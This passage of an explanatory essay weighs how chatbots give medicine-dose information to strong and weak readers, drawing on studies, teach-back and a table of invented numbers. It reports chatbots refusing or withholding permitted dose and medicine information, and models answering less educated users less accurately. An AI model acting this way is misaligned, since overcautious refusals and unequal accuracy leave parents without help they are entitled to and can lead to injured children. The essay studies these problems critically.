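- In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people preferred the reply that used memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one that didn't in 41.9%. When the researchers pushed the models to personalise more, the preference for replies without memory rose to 49.3%.
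- *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) found that dividing stored facts into separate sections, instead of one long list, made them less likely to leak into unrelated answers.

That last technique might keep a user's remark about leaving school from affecting a reply about a fever, though the remark would be useful to a chatbot that tailors its wording to the user.

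A model can also adapt to a reader without imitating them. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six English dialects compared replies that copied how users of the dialect write with replies that left out the features linguists considered inappropriate for a chatbot. They preferred the second kind in about 81% of comparisons and the first in 4%. Claude's broken English would probably have annoyed Alexei even if every answer had been right.

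### Plain language for everyone

Health workers call the alternative "universal precautions", a term from infection control, where staff handle all blood as if it might be infectious because they can't tell by looking. In health literacy, it means assuming that anyone might misunderstand, using plain language with everybody, and asking people to repeat the message in their own words to check that they understood it. This check is called teach-back. The US health agency AHRQ promotes universal precautions for health literacy.

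The main advantage of using plain wording for everyone is that nobody has to guess who reads poorly. Most of the adults with low literacy in the FDA's naloxone study had finished high school, so a chatbot that used schooling to identify poor readers would have missed them. Strong readers need help too, since most of the best readers in the Shreveport study misread the hardest labels. In the later trial, plainer wording reduced errors across all patients.

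Writing plainly for everyone also has drawbacks. Experts may have to ask again for details they would otherwise have got at once, and a developer could treat everyone equally by giving them all too little detail. Plain wording doesn't help people who can't read at all or who need another language, and strong readers can still understand much more of it than weak readers do.

One compromise is what Yousefi and colleagues call a "factual floor". They instructed models to give every user the same core facts when relevant, and to adapt only the tone and vocabulary. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 mentioned prescription medicines for quitting smoking in 22% of its replies to 16-year-olds and 88% of those to 40-year-olds. The instruction narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults by 25 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. But some models gave fewer facts in total, so a developer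 would need to test the instruction on each model.

The teenagers also show why the minimum standard can't be identical for everyone. US regulators haven't approved these medicines for adolescents, and an expert panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against treating them. A chatbot that mentions the medicines equally often to a 16-year-old and a 40-year-old might treat them equally but give poor advice. A child's dose also depends on weight, so the chatbot has to ask about the child even if it ignores how the parent writes.

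Xu and colleagues tried a similar instruction, telling models to keep the medical content the same and adapt only the language. It reduced information loss in most models, but the largest improvements were only about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen. Such an instruction is easy to add, but on this evidence it fixes only a small part of the problem.

Readers could also choose how simple a reply should be. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) evaluates whether models can write a range of versions for users to pick from, and points out that a professor may sometimes want a simple definition. The plain version should come first, with a button for more detail, because someone who can't follow a difficult reply may also miss the button for an easier one.

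### Could a chatbot use teach-back?

After telling a parent the dose, the chatbot could ask, "How much syrup will you give, and when could you give more?" If the parent said "two spoons whenever the fever comes back", the chatbot could correct the mistake before the child got the medicine. Unlike a printed label, a chatbot could check the parent's understanding, and it could do so by voice, in private and as many times as necessary.

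The studies of medicine labels show why it is useful to ask people what they understood. Patients who confidently misread a label had no reason to ask for help, and the researchers discovered the mistakes only by asking them what the label meant.

However, teach-back checks only whether the parent understood the chatbot. If the chatbot gave the wrong dose, the parent could repeat it perfectly and become more confident in it. The check also fails if the chatbot misinterprets the parent's answer. Small models that misread most requests in low-resource languages would be unreliable at checking a spoken answer in Hausa. Telling a parent "That's right" after a wrong answer might be worse than not asking.

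People can also repeat an instruction without being able to follow it, as many patients did in the test with candy pills. In a written chat, the parent could copy the dose from the screen. A better check would be to ask about a new situation, as the FDA does: "You gave the syrup at noon and the fever is back at two. What do you do?" Parents could also send a photo of the filled syringe, if the model can read the markings reliably.

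Many people would close the app before answering, and the share who answer could matter as much as the chatbot's accuracy. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 1,000 parents, 300 misunderstand a dose, half of those 300 answer, and the chatbot detects 80% of the mistakes in their answers. It would catch 120 misunderstandings and miss 180. The parents who are most confused may also be the least likely to reply.

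When a chatbot asks users to repeat instructions in their own words, it can feel like the condescension in the 2024 study. Clinicians, who call this teach-back, try to avoid that by presenting it as a test of their own explanation ("I want to be sure I explained that clearly"). A chatbot could use the same wording and ask everyone regardless of how they write, but only for the few instructions where a mistake could cause serious injury.

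None of the chatbot studies here tested teach-back. The syringe experiment proposed for spoken warnings could test it by adding a group of parents whom the chatbot asks to say the dose back. The researchers would need to count the parents who gave up as well as those who drew the right amount, because teach-back could look better than it is if confused parents dropped out.

### Four meanings of equal protection

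Someone who claims that a chatbot protects strong and weak readers equally could mean any of these:

- Same wording: both groups get the same warning.
- Same refusal rate: the chatbot refuses the same share of each group's requests.
- Same comprehension rate: the same share of each group understands the reply.
- Same harm: the same share of each group, or of the children in their care, gets hurt.

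The table uses invented numbers to show how these can conflict. In each row, 1,000 parents who are strong readers and 1,000 who are weak readers ask how much paracetamol to give a child. They guess the dose if the chatbot refuses or if they misunderstand its reply. A guess injures the child 5% of the time for strong readers, who can usually check the packet, and 20% of the time for weak readers. Real rates would be expected to be much lower, but these keep the arithmetic simple.

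| Policy | Refused: strong / weak readers | Understood the reply: strong / weak readers | Children injured: strong / weak readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording for everyone | 10% / 10% | 80% / 40% | 14 / 128 |
| Easier wording for weak readers | 10% / 10% | 80% / 80% | 14 / 56 |
| Easier wording, teach-back and fewer refusals for weak readers | 10% / 2% | 80% / 95% | 14 / 14 |

When the chatbot uses the same wording for weak and strong readers, it refuses both groups equally often, but nine times as many children of weak readers are injured. If both groups understand the chatbot equally well, there are still four times as many injuries among the weak readers' children, because a weak reader who misunderstands is less likely to discover the mistake. Injuries become equal only when the chatbot uses different wording for weak readers and refuses them less often, and they understand it better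 than strong readers do.

Claude 3 Opus refused less educated Americans about as often as it refused users with no biography, but it answered fewer of their science questions correctly. Comparing only refusal rates would have missed this difference in accuracy.

The right meaning of "working equally well for everyone" depends on whom the safety measure protects. When someone asks how to build a bomb, the chatbot should refuse equally reliably whoever is asking. When a parent asks about a child's dose, the parent would care about equal rates of harm, but these are very hard to measure. If the true injury rates were 1 in 10,000 for one group and 4 in 10,000 for the other, researchers would need to follow more than 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comprehension can be measured with a few hundred people per group, so equal comprehension is the more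 practical target, provided that the test asks parents to measure out a dose as well as explain it.
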